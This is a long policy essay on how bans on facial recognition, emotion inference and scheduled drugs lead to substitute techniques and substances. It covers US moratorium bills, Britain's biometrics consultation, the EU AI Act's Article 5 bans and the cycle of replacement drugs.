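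Typing rhythm is how long someone holds each key and pauses between keys. A website or an employer's computer can record it and a street camera can't, so it could replace a fingerprint at login but not face matching in public. Researchers have also read typing through Wi-Fi. Todt and colleagues list one such system that told 16 people apart with 94.7% accuracy, but that group is far too small to predict how the system would perform in a large office.

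Voice matching works best when the speaker talks directly into a microphone, as on a telephone. A microphone on a street also picks up traffic and other people's conversations. HDIAC's *Biometric Standoff Detection* (2025), a report from a US defence information centre, still describes picking out one person's voice from many as an area of active research.

### Whether face restrictions sped up the alternatives

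In 2019 the trade publication Biometric Update was already reporting, in *Global restrictions on facial recognition speed up development of new biometric surveillance*, that limits on face matching had pushed developers towards other signals, such as gait, heartbeat and Wi-Fi. In the headline the cause is restrictions, but in the opening sentence it is controversy and a "lack of proper regulation", which is nearly the opposite.

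The examples don't support the headline either. Police in Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing were testing Watrix's gait software, but they had no face recognition ban to get around, and China's government already used surveillance cameras and biometric technology widely. They could use gait to recognise people whose faces were hidden or too far away, and Biometric Update noted that many cameras collected both face and gait data to improve accuracy. City ordinances in California didn't bind the Pentagon. The article's Wi-Fi example, a University of California project that detected presence and movement, dates from 2018, a year before San Francisco's ban.

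Wi-Fi identification is older still. *ARGUS* cites WiWho, a 2016 system that, according to Todt and colleagues, distinguished six people with 80% accuracy. By 2018, CrossSense had reached the same accuracy with 100 people. Those dates better fit the simpler account that engineers were already improving these methods for their own reasons. Cheap Wi-Fi hardware and better neural networks would have helped with or without a ban, and armed forces want to identify people at a distance whether or not the law restricts facial recognition.

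Unease about cameras seems to have affected how researchers present their work. Todt and colleagues found that many papers on Wi-Fi identification call it "privacy-preserving" or less intrusive. They reject that description because the signal passes through walls and people don't notice it. Veritone markets tracking by clothing in a similar way. Controversy over faces may have helped other identification methods attract money or customers. Showing that restrictions sped up the research itself would require comparing the growth of papers and patents before and after 2019, in places with and without restrictions.

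### The 2026 federal moratorium

A legislature can write a broader ban to avoid having to ban each new modality separately. On 25 September 2026, five Democrats in the US Congress, led in the Senate by Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. According to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), the bill would stop federal agencies from using systems that identify people by face, voice, gait or other permanent physical characteristics until Congress passed an act allowing it. It would also bar courts from admitting information that agencies collected in breach of it, and let people sue if an agency misused their data. Versions introduced in earlier Congresses, including U.S. Congress' *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* (2023), did not become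 law.

The *ICE Out of Our Faces Act*, a narrower bill that Markey introduced in the U.S. Congress earlier in 2026, would bind only immigration officers. Besides face and voice recognition, it covers automated processes that help to identify someone by "gait or other immutable characteristic ascertained from a distance". IANS summarizes the moratorium in similar terms, though the two bills' exact wording may differ.

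San Francisco's ban defines only face recognition, so a gait program falls outside it, and the city can control such a program only through the separate rule that departments need approval for surveillance tools. Markey's wording explicitly includes gait. It would probably also cover the Karlsruhe method, which uses radio to sense a person's walk. A heartbeat read by laser is probably covered too. Hearts speed up and age, but gait also changes with injury and footwear, and the drafters still treated it as immutable, so a court could hardly require that a characteristic never change. Typing rhythm is more doubtful, since it depends on practice and on the keyboard, and it isn't clear that a website observes it "from a distance".

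Clothing is not immutable, so this clause doesn't cover a program that works only from clothing. Another clause covers software that logs characteristics of the "face, head, or body" to infer where someone is, which might include a tracker that uses build. A body-camera bill that went before the U.S. Congress in 2024 dropped the word "immutable" and referred to "gait, iris, fingerprint, or other characteristic ascertained from a distance". Although the last phrase looks wide enough to include clothing, courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things of the same kind, so they might exclude clothing because it has little in common with the listed items.

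Wider wording also covers techniques that lawmakers want to keep. Markey's bill exempts fingerprints and palm prints not taken from a distance. Biometric Update's *New York Senate committee advances ban on police use of biometric surveillance* describes a state bill with exceptions for mobile fingerprint scanners and the state's DNA database.

Broader bans may also win fewer votes. Only Democrats sponsored the September moratorium, whereas the Republicans John Kennedy, Roger Marshall and Steve Daines were among the backers of U.S. Congress' *To limit the use of facial recognition technology in airports*, which covers only one technique in one setting. But the airport bill would affect far fewer agencies, so its wider support may have little to do with how it defines the technology.

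## Britain's plan to regulate face matching, inference and object recognition together

The British government wants its police to use more face matching under clearer rules, and in December 2025 it asked the public which other techniques those rules should cover. It plans no ban like the one in the American moratorium bill, which would stop federal agencies from identifying people by a whole group of bodily signals.

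Like the consent rule in Illinois, rules on police use can encourage substitution without banning anything. If officers need an outside body's permission to search for a face but not for a jacket, searching for the jacket becomes more attractive.

Britain has no statute specifically for police face matching. Forces rely on common-law powers and general laws on data protection, human rights and equality. The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, gives an example in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). A resident of Croydon, in south London, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's own papers to understand the legal basis for the face-matching cameras on their high street. Ten forces in England and Wales have used live facial recognition, which checks passers-by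 against a watch list. Police also run over 25,000 searches a month that compare pictures from crime scenes and elsewhere with images of people previously arrested.

### Three classes and four questions

The consultation sorts the techniques into three classes:

- Biometric technologies match fingerprints, DNA or faces. Voice and iris recognition appear as emerging examples.
- Inferential technologies analyse the body and its movements to work out something about the person, such as an emotion or an action. One example is software that watches live video of a known suicide spot and alerts the police when someone keeps pacing there.
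- Object recognition matches things such as hats, bags and vehicles.

The Home Office illustrates object recognition with an example in which police search hundreds of hours of recorded high-street footage for a jacket of a particular colour and style, to trace the route of someone wanted for a violent offence. This is close to what Veritone Track does, so British officials were considering the substitute before they had written any rule on facial recognition.

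Track would not fit neatly into any one class, because it also uses body size. Build is not an object. Britain's Data Protection Act requires biometric data to identify a person uniquely, which build does not do. Build could count as inferential, but the examples in that class are about what people feel or do. If a bill copied the three classes word for word, lawyers could argue about whether it covered software that follows people by build alone.

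The consultation's first three questions each ask whether the new law should apply to one of the three classes. Question 4 asks whether the types of technology the law covers should be "flexible", so that others can be added later, or whether Parliament should consider each new technology. The consultation did not cover covert surveillance because a separate regime already governs it.

### Arguments for a wide scope

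The law-reform charity JUSTICE (2026) asked for a definition based on "purpose and function". It would cover any tool used for law enforcement that identifies, classifies, matches, monitors, infers information about or profiles people. The definition doesn't name specific techniques such as searching for someone by their jacket or recognising people by their effect on a Wi-Fi signal, but it would cover both, the jacket search because it monitors someone.

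The civil liberties group Liberty argues in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that the law should not leave out a tool that raises the same human rights concerns as face matching merely because it works differently. It points out that police may use gait or voice recognition "alongside or instead of" face matching. Big Brother Watch (2026), which campaigns against surveillance, wanted the law to restrict by default real-time recognition that uses gait or heart rhythm.

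Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), academics who study AI in criminal justice, drafted their own definition in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*. It starts with activities such as scanning, prediction and categorisation. It also explicitly includes the automated tracking of images of someone's "possessions, clothes/footwear or distinguishing features", because an object is often a proxy for identifying its owner. They also report that police in Cumbria have tried BriefCam, the video-analysis program that Boston's police had before their city's ban.

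"Distinguishing features" would probably cover a person's build, but the definition still lists the kinds of information used as well as the activities. If police followed someone by the location of his phone, a court would have to decide whether the phone's location was "behavioural" information.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), agreed that the law should cover all three classes. But the ICO noted in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation* (2026) that data protection law already applies when police use object recognition to identify particular people or make decisions about them. A jacket search is therefore subject to more rules in Britain than it might be in an American city that bans only face recognition. The ICO warned that a new law general enough to cover all present and future biometric technologies might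 add little to existing protections. An officer told only that a search must be strictly necessary and proportionate still wouldn't know whether a stolen bicycle justifies searching a whole high street for a red jacket.

### Arguments for leaving some techniques out

Jonathan Hall, a barrister and Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, was more cautious. In his *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), he warned against asking Parliament for one detailed law on emerging technologies. He suggested that some machine inferences may not differ in principle from old-fashioned detective work. He feared that a single scheme could stifle techniques that many people take for granted in their jobs, such as using AI, or encourage officers to use computers away from the office.

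His worry applies to the JUSTICE definition. Read literally, it covers a spreadsheet that sorts suspects by age, or a chatbot that summarises what witnesses said about a named man. Parliament could exempt such tools or put them in a low-risk tier, as Oswald and colleagues propose for the least intrusive activities, but someone would have to decide which tools qualify.

Asress Gikay, who teaches law at Brunel University of London, favoured a broad law that left out automated number-plate readers. He argues in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) that the readers already have their own rules and don't involve biometric data or similarly intrusive analysis. Liberty wanted them included, partly because its journalists had found police using an app that searches plate readings for "suspicious" journeys. The cameras and readings are the same as before, but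 police can now use them to pick out drivers whom nobody had suspected. An exemption for a named technique can therefore become outdated, just as a ban can.

Gikay was also sceptical of clothing searches, since many people own the same jacket and he saw no reliable evidence that software could link a jacket to the right person. He would still want the law to cover the technique, but would ask for better evidence before police fully adopt it. That seems right, because a search that often picks out the wrong person needs rules at least as much as an accurate one.

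Police and industry figures said less about scope. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the director of PoliceAI welcomed a clearer framework for facial recognition, and the trade body techUK said its members supported clear and consistent regulation, but neither said whether the rules should cover recognition of jackets or gestures. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, was more explicit. It backed a single framework that includes emerging surveillance technologies, according to Local Government Lawyer's *LGA calls for consolidated legal safeguards for police use of facial recognition*.

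### Functional definitions and extendable lists

Privacy International (2026), a charity that campaigns on surveillance, opposed a flexible law. It argued that techniques differ in how far they intrude on people's rights, so the law should name each one and set out its conditions and safeguards, and Parliament should amend the law to add others. The consultation paper mentions iris recognition and describes gait only as "the way they walk", but the charity complained that it mentioned neither. This mistake somewhat supports the charity's case, because even a specialist reader had trouble telling which techniques the plan covered.

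Oswald and colleagues thought a closed list would need revision almost as soon as it came into force. Drafters can make the law more flexible in several ways, but Question 4 doesn't distinguish between them. A functional definition automatically covers any new technique that does the described job, while an extendable list covers it only after someone adds it, which may require a new Act or only ministerial regulations under an existing one. Gikay wanted general rules in an Act and detailed ones in regulations and codes of practice, and Hall suggested letting the regulator issue provisional permissions for novel techniques.

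| Way of setting scope | Who brings in a new technique | Likely delay | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional definition | Nobody has to, though a regulator or court settles disputes | None on paper | Police and public may not know where the limits are |
| List extended by Act | Parliament, which can amend the proposal | Often years | The technique may spread before Parliament acts |
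| List extended by regulations | A minister, usually with Parliament's approval | Perhaps months | Parliament can normally only accept or reject the text |
| Provisional permission | The regulator | Perhaps weeks | Unelected officials make the first decision |

The consultation shows how slow it can be to regulate through an Act. The Home Office said its response was due within 12 weeks, but published it almost 38 weeks after the closing date. According to Big Brother Watch, British police had begun public trials of live facial recognition ten years before that.

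If a police force bought software that recognises people by the sound of their footsteps, rules based on a functional definition would apply from the first day, though the force's lawyers might argue that the software only sorts noises. If the rules instead listed the techniques they covered, and unlisted techniques remained lawful under general powers, the force could use the software until Parliament or a minister added the technique to the list. If police could use only listed techniques, the force would have to wait until it was added.

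JUSTICE and Oswald and colleagues both wanted the stricter default, under which any use of a technology within a broad definition is unlawful unless it meets the law's conditions. Hall's provisional permissions would make this default easier for the police to accept, because counter-terrorism officers could try a new tool under supervision without waiting for legislation. If Parliament did not ban emotion recognition outright, Liberty proposed a "technology-blind" approach as a fallback. A regulator would set tests of scientific validity and effects on rights, and bar any tool that failed them, whatever it was said to detect.

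Adding gait recognition to the list of techniques that the British framework regulates could give police an explicit power to use it, with some conditions, whereas adding it to a ban would stop them from using it. A minister who can extend the list may therefore be able to extend police powers without a full debate, which is a good reason to involve Parliament even though it is slow.

### The government's response and the Police Reform Bill

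The government replied on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statutory framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies", with specific powers and obligations for those authorised to use them. It also promises an independent oversight body and says the framework will support the adoption of emerging biometric and "overt surveillance technologies". That last phrase would include searching street cameras for a particular jacket and using software to look for suspicious movements.

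According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Home Office received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion. A count of the answers to Question 4 would also be hard to interpret, because respondents could have ticked "yes" whether they wanted a functional definition or wanted ministers to extend a list.

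Despite the broad wording, different techniques may face different conditions. According to the Home Office announcement, a specific law will require facial recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so that officers use it only where they believe wanted people could be present. If the bill applies that condition to faces alone, a force without such intelligence could still use software to search the same street for someone wearing a particular jacket. The general safeguards apply more widely. The new body will oversee "current and future technologies", and may seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Every technology that police use will need independent testing for bias.

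The plan also partly addresses the risk that use of these techniques will shift to other actors. In December the government proposed to cover only law enforcement work, but it now intends to include some safeguarding work by public bodies. Businesses will get a separate code. Big Brother Watch wanted the same law to cover private users, and cited the company that manages Granary Square in London, which had a secret agreement to share photographs with the Metropolitan Police.

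Shops can also switch techniques. Gikay describes software from the company Veesion that detects shoplifting gestures and blurs people's faces, sold as an alternative to live facial recognition. The Home Office describes the business code as applying to firms that use facial recognition, while EconoTimes describes it as covering the technologies more generally. On the narrower reading, a shop could avoid the code by using Veesion's software instead of facial recognition.

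William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan on 17 November. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he calls it "essential" that Parliament can add other technologies in future. Parliament can always do that by passing another Act, so he presumably means a quicker route, such as regulations that need its approval.

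The government intends to legislate through its Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced to Parliament when Webster made his statement. He asked which safeguards the bill would contain and which the government would leave to a code of practice. He also asked who would judge whether a particular technology works and is acceptable.

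## The European Union's bans on emotion inference and live biometric identification

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, lists forbidden practices, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Point (f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education. Point (h) bans live biometric identification of people in public for law enforcement. Both bans look function-based because neither names a technique such as face matching, but an employer may still analyse what staff write, and police may still identify people from recordings.

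### How biometric data limits the emotion ban

Article 5(1)(f) forbids companies from selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not specify a method, so read alone, it covers software that infers an employee's mood from her emails as well as from webcam video.

The limit comes from Article 3(39) of the Act, which defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". The ban does not use that term, but the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, apply the definition to it. The Commission does this to keep the ban consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, which depend on the same definition. The examples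 in Recital 18, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, are also bodily expressions, such as a frown, a hand movement or a raised voice.

A court could disagree, because the next ban in the list, point (g), forbids systems that sort people by race, political opinions and similar traits "based on their biometric data". Point (f) lacks that phrase, and a judge might treat the omission as deliberate. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). When legislators amended Article 5 in July 2026, they added bans on AI-made sexual images but kept the old wording of the emotion ban, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

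The meaning of biometric data is also in dispute. The AI Act repeats most of the GDPR's definition but leaves out the condition that the data allow unique identification. The Commission therefore applies the ban to software that can tell a bored face from a cheerful one even if it can't identify the person. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that, under Recital 14, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. On that reading, many emotion systems would fall outside the ban.

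In the Commission's view, written text falls outside the ban under either definition. Its example is software that infers emotion from text to define the tone of an article, but it also lists all emotion inference without biometric data as out of scope, which would include inference from the text of an employee's private messages. Typing rhythm, however, is biometric, so the ban covers software that infers a worker's anger from how hard and fast she types "fine, I'll do it", but not software that infers it from the words.

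A lawyer could argue that the worker's writing style is also a behavioural characteristic, since software can identify some authors by it. The guidelines make this argument difficult because they describe behavioural biometrics in terms of movements, gestures and motor skills.

### An employer who scores staff mood

Suppose a company wants a daily mood score for everyone in its call centre. How EU law treats this depends on what data the software uses, how the company uses the score and whose mood is scored.

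| What the software scores | Status under the AI Act, following the Commission |
| --- | --- |
| An employee's mood from facial expressions on video | Banned |
| An employee's mood from tone of voice | Banned |
| An employee's mood from typing rhythm | Banned |
| An employee's mood from the words of chat messages, where the score strongly influences appraisals | Outside the ban, probably high-risk |
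| A team's mood from the words of chat messages, with no effect on how managers treat anyone | Probably neither |
| Customers' mood from tone of voice | Outside the ban, high-risk |

The Act allows high-risk systems but imposes duties on their makers and users, such as data quality, transparency and human oversight. Emotion recognition from biometric data is high-risk wherever the ban does not apply. Chat analysis can also be high-risk, because the Act separately covers systems used in employment. In May 2026 the Commission issued draft guidelines on these rules. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system may be high-risk if its output heavily influences how an employer evaluates workers, even when a manager formally makes the decision.

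Whether a chat-scoring system counts as high-risk makes little practical difference for now. The law firm Arthur Cox gives 2 December 2027 as the new deadline for high-risk systems in areas such as biometrics and employment, sixteen months after the original. Until then, an employer that switches from webcams to chat analysis avoids the ban and does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, though data protection and employment law still apply.

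The company could also try to keep its cameras and microphones. It could transcribe calls and score only the transcript, which omits tone. The guidelines' treatment of text seems to allow this, although transcription still requires processing the employee's voice. The company could also count smiles. The Commission does not regard observing that someone is smiling as emotion recognition, and gives the example of a broadcaster counting how often its presenters smile at the camera. A program that concludes the presenter is happy would be inferring an emotion. If the program reports only smiles per hour and a manager concludes that the presenter is happy, it is less clear who has inferred the emotion, though the guidelines do cover expressions used to infer emotions.

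In its guidelines, the European Commission says a company can't avoid the ban on emotion inference by renaming the emotion, such as by calling anger an "angry attitude". Averaging emotions across a group doesn't avoid the ban either, because the guidelines treat software that monitors a team's emotional tone from voices and faces in video calls as banned.

The medical and safety exception is narrow. An employer may measure stress in someone who operates dangerous machinery, but may not monitor staff generally for stress, burnout or depression. Tiredness counts as a physical state, not an emotion, so a system that warns a sleepy driver falls outside the definition. The guidelines also allow call centres to use emotion recognition for personal training if the results are not shared with human resources staff and do not affect the working relationship. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight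 on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) points out that this exemption is not in the Act.

### Whether words can replace faces and voices

In Recital 44, the legislators gave two main reasons for the emotion inference ban. They had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology, because the way people express emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even in the same person over time. They also cited the weak position of workers and students, who can't easily refuse it.

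Both reasons apply to text to some extent. An employee who writes "great, another meeting" may be pleased or sarcastic, and her manager has the same power over her whether he reads a score based on her face or on her messages. Text analysis is less intrusive in one respect, because it uses words she chose to send, while a camera can record expressions she did not mean to show. But an employer that reads all her private messages still invades her privacy.

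A ban on all emotion inference at work would also prohibit useful tools. A program that flags abusive messages to a moderator may have to infer anger, and a program that summarises a staff survey may report that people are frustrated. Legislators could exempt such tools, but would have to describe them in the law. Limiting the ban to inference from biometric data avoids that problem, but it lets employers infer emotions from text instead.

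Language models make the substitute cheap because an employer can give a general-purpose chatbot a week of messages and ask it to score each person's emotions, without buying specialist software. The ban also applies to general-purpose systems. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider whose model can recognise emotions should exclude forbidden uses in its terms and act if it learns that a customer is breaking them. The Commission does not read the ban as covering the scoring of chat messages, so the provider has no such duty for that use.

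How well text analysis can replace biometric systems depends on what the employer wants to know. Developers can test text software against labels from human readers, but readers can only judge what a message expresses. A customer-service agent may write cheerfully to everyone while planning to resign. Testing biometric systems on actors creates the same problem, since an acted scowl is easier to classify than the expression of an angry person trying to stay polite. High accuracy on labelled messages or posed faces therefore doesn't show which method works better in an office. A fair comparison would score the same employees from video, voice and chat over the same days, and check each score against what they privately report feeling.

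Even a less accurate method might satisfy an employer that only wants to know which team is unhappy. Chat is also easier to use, because the company already stores it and needs no cameras.

Growth in text products would not by itself show that the ban caused a switch, because companies commonly run sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive, neutral or negative, on reviews and customer feedback. Holla's *The AI Act explained* warns that sentiment analysis and emotion recognition systems can be hard to tell apart. Better evidence would be a vendor withdrawing a face or voice product from European workplaces and offering the same customers a text version, or employers' purchasing records from before and after February 2025.

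Legislators elsewhere must also choose which inputs a ban covers. Santiago (2026), in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, reported on a proposed statewide ban that would also cover the collection of neural data. A ban of this kind covers chat messages only if its definition of emotion reading doesn't require a signal from the body.

### The limits of the live identification ban

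Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in "publicly accessible" spaces for law enforcement, with some exceptions. The ban covers many more modalities than an American face-only ban. Recital 15 includes body shape, gait, voice, heart rate and odour among the features used for biometric identification, so a police force cannot avoid the ban by switching from face recognition to gait recognition.

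A tracker might still be able to follow a person by their jacket, because biometric identification means comparing someone's bodily data with data in a reference database, and clothing is not bodily data. Body shape is bodily data, so a tracker that compares a passer-by's build with a stored picture could fall under the ban. The Commission also says that following a suspect to see where he escapes can count as identification, which makes it harder to argue that a tracker only finds more footage of a person without identifying them. Each of the ban's other conditions leaves a different variant of the technique allowed.

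"Remote" excludes systems in which people actively take part. A passport gate compares a traveller's face with the picture in her passport, and a metro gate may admit passengers who deliberately step up to a sensor. Signs announcing cameras do not make a system non-remote, because people must consciously present themselves. Recital 17 justifies the exclusion on the ground that such checks have a minor effect on rights compared with scanning crowds. But the Commission also accepts a system at a nuclear plant that refuses someone entry and then checks his face against a terrorist watch list. A football ground that moved its cameras from the ceiling to the turnstiles could likewise argue that its system is not remote, even though fans would have little choice but to use it if they wanted to see the match.

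Critics largely accept this limit. *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide from EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, defends the word "remote" as the best way to single out mass surveillance. It defines remoteness by distance combined with the possibility that people might not know a system is scanning them, since no fixed number of metres would work.

"Publicly accessible" covers any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, including a shop or a concert with tickets. It excludes online spaces, prisons, border controls and workplaces that only staff can enter. The ban therefore applies in an airport's main hall but not at its passport control, and police may use live identification in a chat room. Limiting the ban to public places fits Recital 32's concern that live identification in public creates a feeling of constant surveillance and discourages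 people from assembling. Excluding online spaces fits that concern less well, because people organise protests there too.

"Law enforcement" covers the police and anyone acting on their behalf. The guidelines allow a shopping mall to use live face recognition to look for shoplifters on its own account, but not if the police have entrusted it with the task. A private body acts on behalf of the police only if it works under their instructions and supervision. A network like Project NOLA in New Orleans, which is privately run and sends alerts to officers, might therefore fall outside the ban in Europe unless the police directed it.

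Other law closes much of this gap, because the ban expressly leaves the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data in force for uses outside law enforcement. The Commission cites the Dutch data protection authority's warning to a supermarket over live face recognition, and similar objections to its use at football grounds in France and Spain. EDRi wanted the AI Act to bind shops and local councils as well as police, because companies were exploiting exceptions in the GDPR and regulators were having to pursue them.

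The ban also applies only to use, so a city may install cameras with live face recognition built in, provided its police do not switch on that function for a forbidden purpose. An inspector needs the system's logs to check whether police have broken the ban, because the cameras look the same either way.

### Identification after a delay

The ban on biometric identification covers only "real-time" use, so police can record a street and run the same face-matching software on the footage later. This is the largest variant the Act still allows, though it treats it as high-risk.

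Article 3(42) counts "limited short delays" as real-time, to stop police from evading the ban with a token pause, but it doesn't specify a number of minutes. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a delay is significant, and the search therefore not real-time, at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded him. A search 20 minutes after recording could therefore be allowed for footage from a metro entrance, which a person might leave in two minutes, but forbidden for footage from a football match, where he might stay for two hours.

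Two examples in the guidelines show how much the delay matters. In the first, police have witness descriptions of a burglar and run live face recognition around a neighbourhood for a weekend. The AI Act forbids this because burglary is not on its list of serious crimes. In the second, police compare recorded street video with photographs from social media to identify someone who organised a street protest without notifying the authorities, an offence with a maximum sentence of six months. The Act does not ban this, although the offence is far less serious than those for which it permits live searches.

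The Commission doubts whether the protest search would be lawful under other rules. It bases the example on *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that using face recognition against a peaceful protester was disproportionate. Police data protection law also requires such searches to be strictly necessary. The delayed search therefore carries legal risk, mostly from laws other than the ban.

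Legislators treated live use more severely because, according to Recital 32, its effects are immediate and officers have limited opportunity to check or correct a match before they act. A false match at a station entrance can lead to a wrongful stop within a minute, while a detective working from recordings has time to compare the pictures and look for an alibi.

EDRi rejects the distinction between live and delayed identification on human rights grounds. People may stay away from a protest if police can identify them next week, and stored recordings let police reconstruct where someone went and whom they met over months or years. That objection seems right about protest and privacy, but the legislators' reason for the distinction is stronger for mistaken arrests. Delayed identification is a poor substitute for live identification when police need to stop an attacker who is still on the move.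 It is nearly as good for finding out who attended a demonstration, and can be better because police can search footage recorded before they had a suspect.

EDRi's guide, written a year and a half before the Act's final text, described delayed use as far more common than live use. The proposal at that time already banned only live use. If the guide was right, most police use of biometric identification was already outside the ban and could continue without a change in technique.

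### Exceptions, national law and enforcement

Even live use is lawful for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. According to Recital 33, the public interest can outweigh the risks in such cases. EDRi, which wanted no exceptions, called those in the original proposal a "blueprint" for mass surveillance.

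Police can't rely on these exceptions unless their country has passed a law that allows them, so the ban is much stricter in a country with no such law than in one that adopts all three. Even with a law in place, each use normally needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency police may start first and apply within 24 hours. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, such as a particular drug trafficker they expect at a festival, and may not scan the crowd in the hope of finding someone on a long list.

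For the first six months after the bans took effect, there were no fines and no designated authorities to monitor compliance, though affected people could go to national courts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, since August 2025. The Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor now share responsibility for enforcement.

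National regulators had already acted against emotion inference under data protection law. In 2022 the Hungarian authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded customer calls. It stressed that the employees on those calls were in a vulnerable position, and it treated the voice data as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data. The same approach could cover a chat-scoring program, because an employee's messages are personal data even if they are not biometric. The Dutch authority reads the AI Act's emotion ban broadly, to include home working, recruitment and the inference of intentions, which Article 5(1)(f) does not mention.

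The Act requires national authorities to report each year on police use of live identification, including how many requests courts or other authorities decided and with what result. The Commission must publish the combined figures. Comparing them with counts of delayed searches by the same forces could show whether police who lose access to live identification run more searches on recordings.

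## Drugs and chemical weapons: bans by molecule, by effect and by purpose

Coroners, customs officers and survey teams have counted illegal drugs for decades, so substitution is easier to measure here than in policing. Most drug laws are also technique-based in an unusually strict sense, because they list individual molecules in schedules and treat a closely related molecule as a different substance.

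### How an unlisted drug replaces a listed one

A new drug spreads, doctors and police gather evidence of harm, and after some months or years a government adds the drug to its list of controlled drugs. Producers then switch to a related drug with similar effects that isn't on the list. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), which monitors this cycle, calls it a "reactive replacement strategy" in *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026).

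HHC, a modified cannabinoid sold as a legal alternative to cannabis, is a recent case. It first appeared in Europe in 2022, according to EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), and came under international control in December 2025. By then, laboratories had found 40 drugs of the same general type on European markets. Sellers now offer at least two of them as replacements for HHC.

The number of new substances that European countries report each year has risen and fallen. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) gives 48 for 2011, 101 for 2014, 98 for 2015, 66 for 2016 and 51 for 2017. In 2025 there were 50. EUDA attributes part of the decline to controls in Europe and in the countries where producers work. But the number of new molecules is a poor measure of how much people take. In the latest year with data, European authorities seized or recorded as imports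 a record 55 tonnes of new substances, mostly synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants. Producers need a new molecule only when an old one becomes hard to sell, so the market can grow even as fewer new molecules appear.

Some buyers choose a substitute knowingly. EUDA notes that some consumers may see cathinones as "functionally equivalent" to amphetamine and cocaine, and buy them because they are cheaper. But suppliers often make the switch, and some buyers don't know that the drug has changed. In 2025 sellers increasingly passed off one cathinone as another, and poisonings rose.

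### Mephedrone before and after the British ban

British users could once buy mephedrone, a cathinone, legally online. *An observational study on the sub-acute effects of mephedrone* links its rapid spread in 2009 and 2010 to legal sales, heavy media coverage, and a shortage of good ecstasy and cocaine. So some users were already substituting it for those drugs before any law banned it by name.

Britain banned mephedrone in April 2010. Use among people aged 16 to 24 fell from 4.4% in 2010/11 to 0.5% in 2017. The survey asked about use in the previous twelve months, so the first figure covers time both before and after the ban and is not a clean baseline. Ecstasy also became easier to find again in those years, which would have drawn people away from mephedrone even without the ban.

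Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, counted the drugs that laboratories detected in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland after taking psychoactive drugs. Mephedrone was detected in 7 deaths in 2009 and 46 in 2010. After the ban, the number fell to 25 in 2011, rose to 34 by 2015 and fell to 7 in 2016.

Two laws came shortly before that second drop. China, the source of much of the supply, banned mephedrone in October 2015, and Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act took effect in May 2016. The Chinese ban is the more likely cause, because mephedrone had already been illegal in Britain for six years and the act did not change its status. Rock and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the laws came too close together. Detecting mephedrone also doesn't prove that it caused the death, and some laboratories probably weren't looking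 for it in the early years.

Other stimulants rose and fell after it. Ethylphenidate appeared in 3 deaths in 2013 and 20 in 2014. Ministers imposed a temporary ban in April 2015, and the count fell to 10 that year and 1 the next. The count for methiopropamine reached 18 in 2015 and fell to 1 by 2017. This pattern fits the cycle of replacement, though death counts can't show that the same people moved from one drug to the next.

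Rock and colleagues suspect that the 2016 act pushed users back to cocaine, which was detected in 502 deaths in 2015 and 1,779 in 2022. Their yearly counts only weakly support this. Cocaine detections grew by 19% to 27% a year from 2013 to 2015 and by 19% to 31% a year from 2016 to 2019, so the trend hardly changed after the act. Detections of new stimulants also fell far less than cocaine detections rose. New stimulants peaked at 114 detections in 2015 and then averaged about 40 a year, while cocaine rose by almost 1,300.

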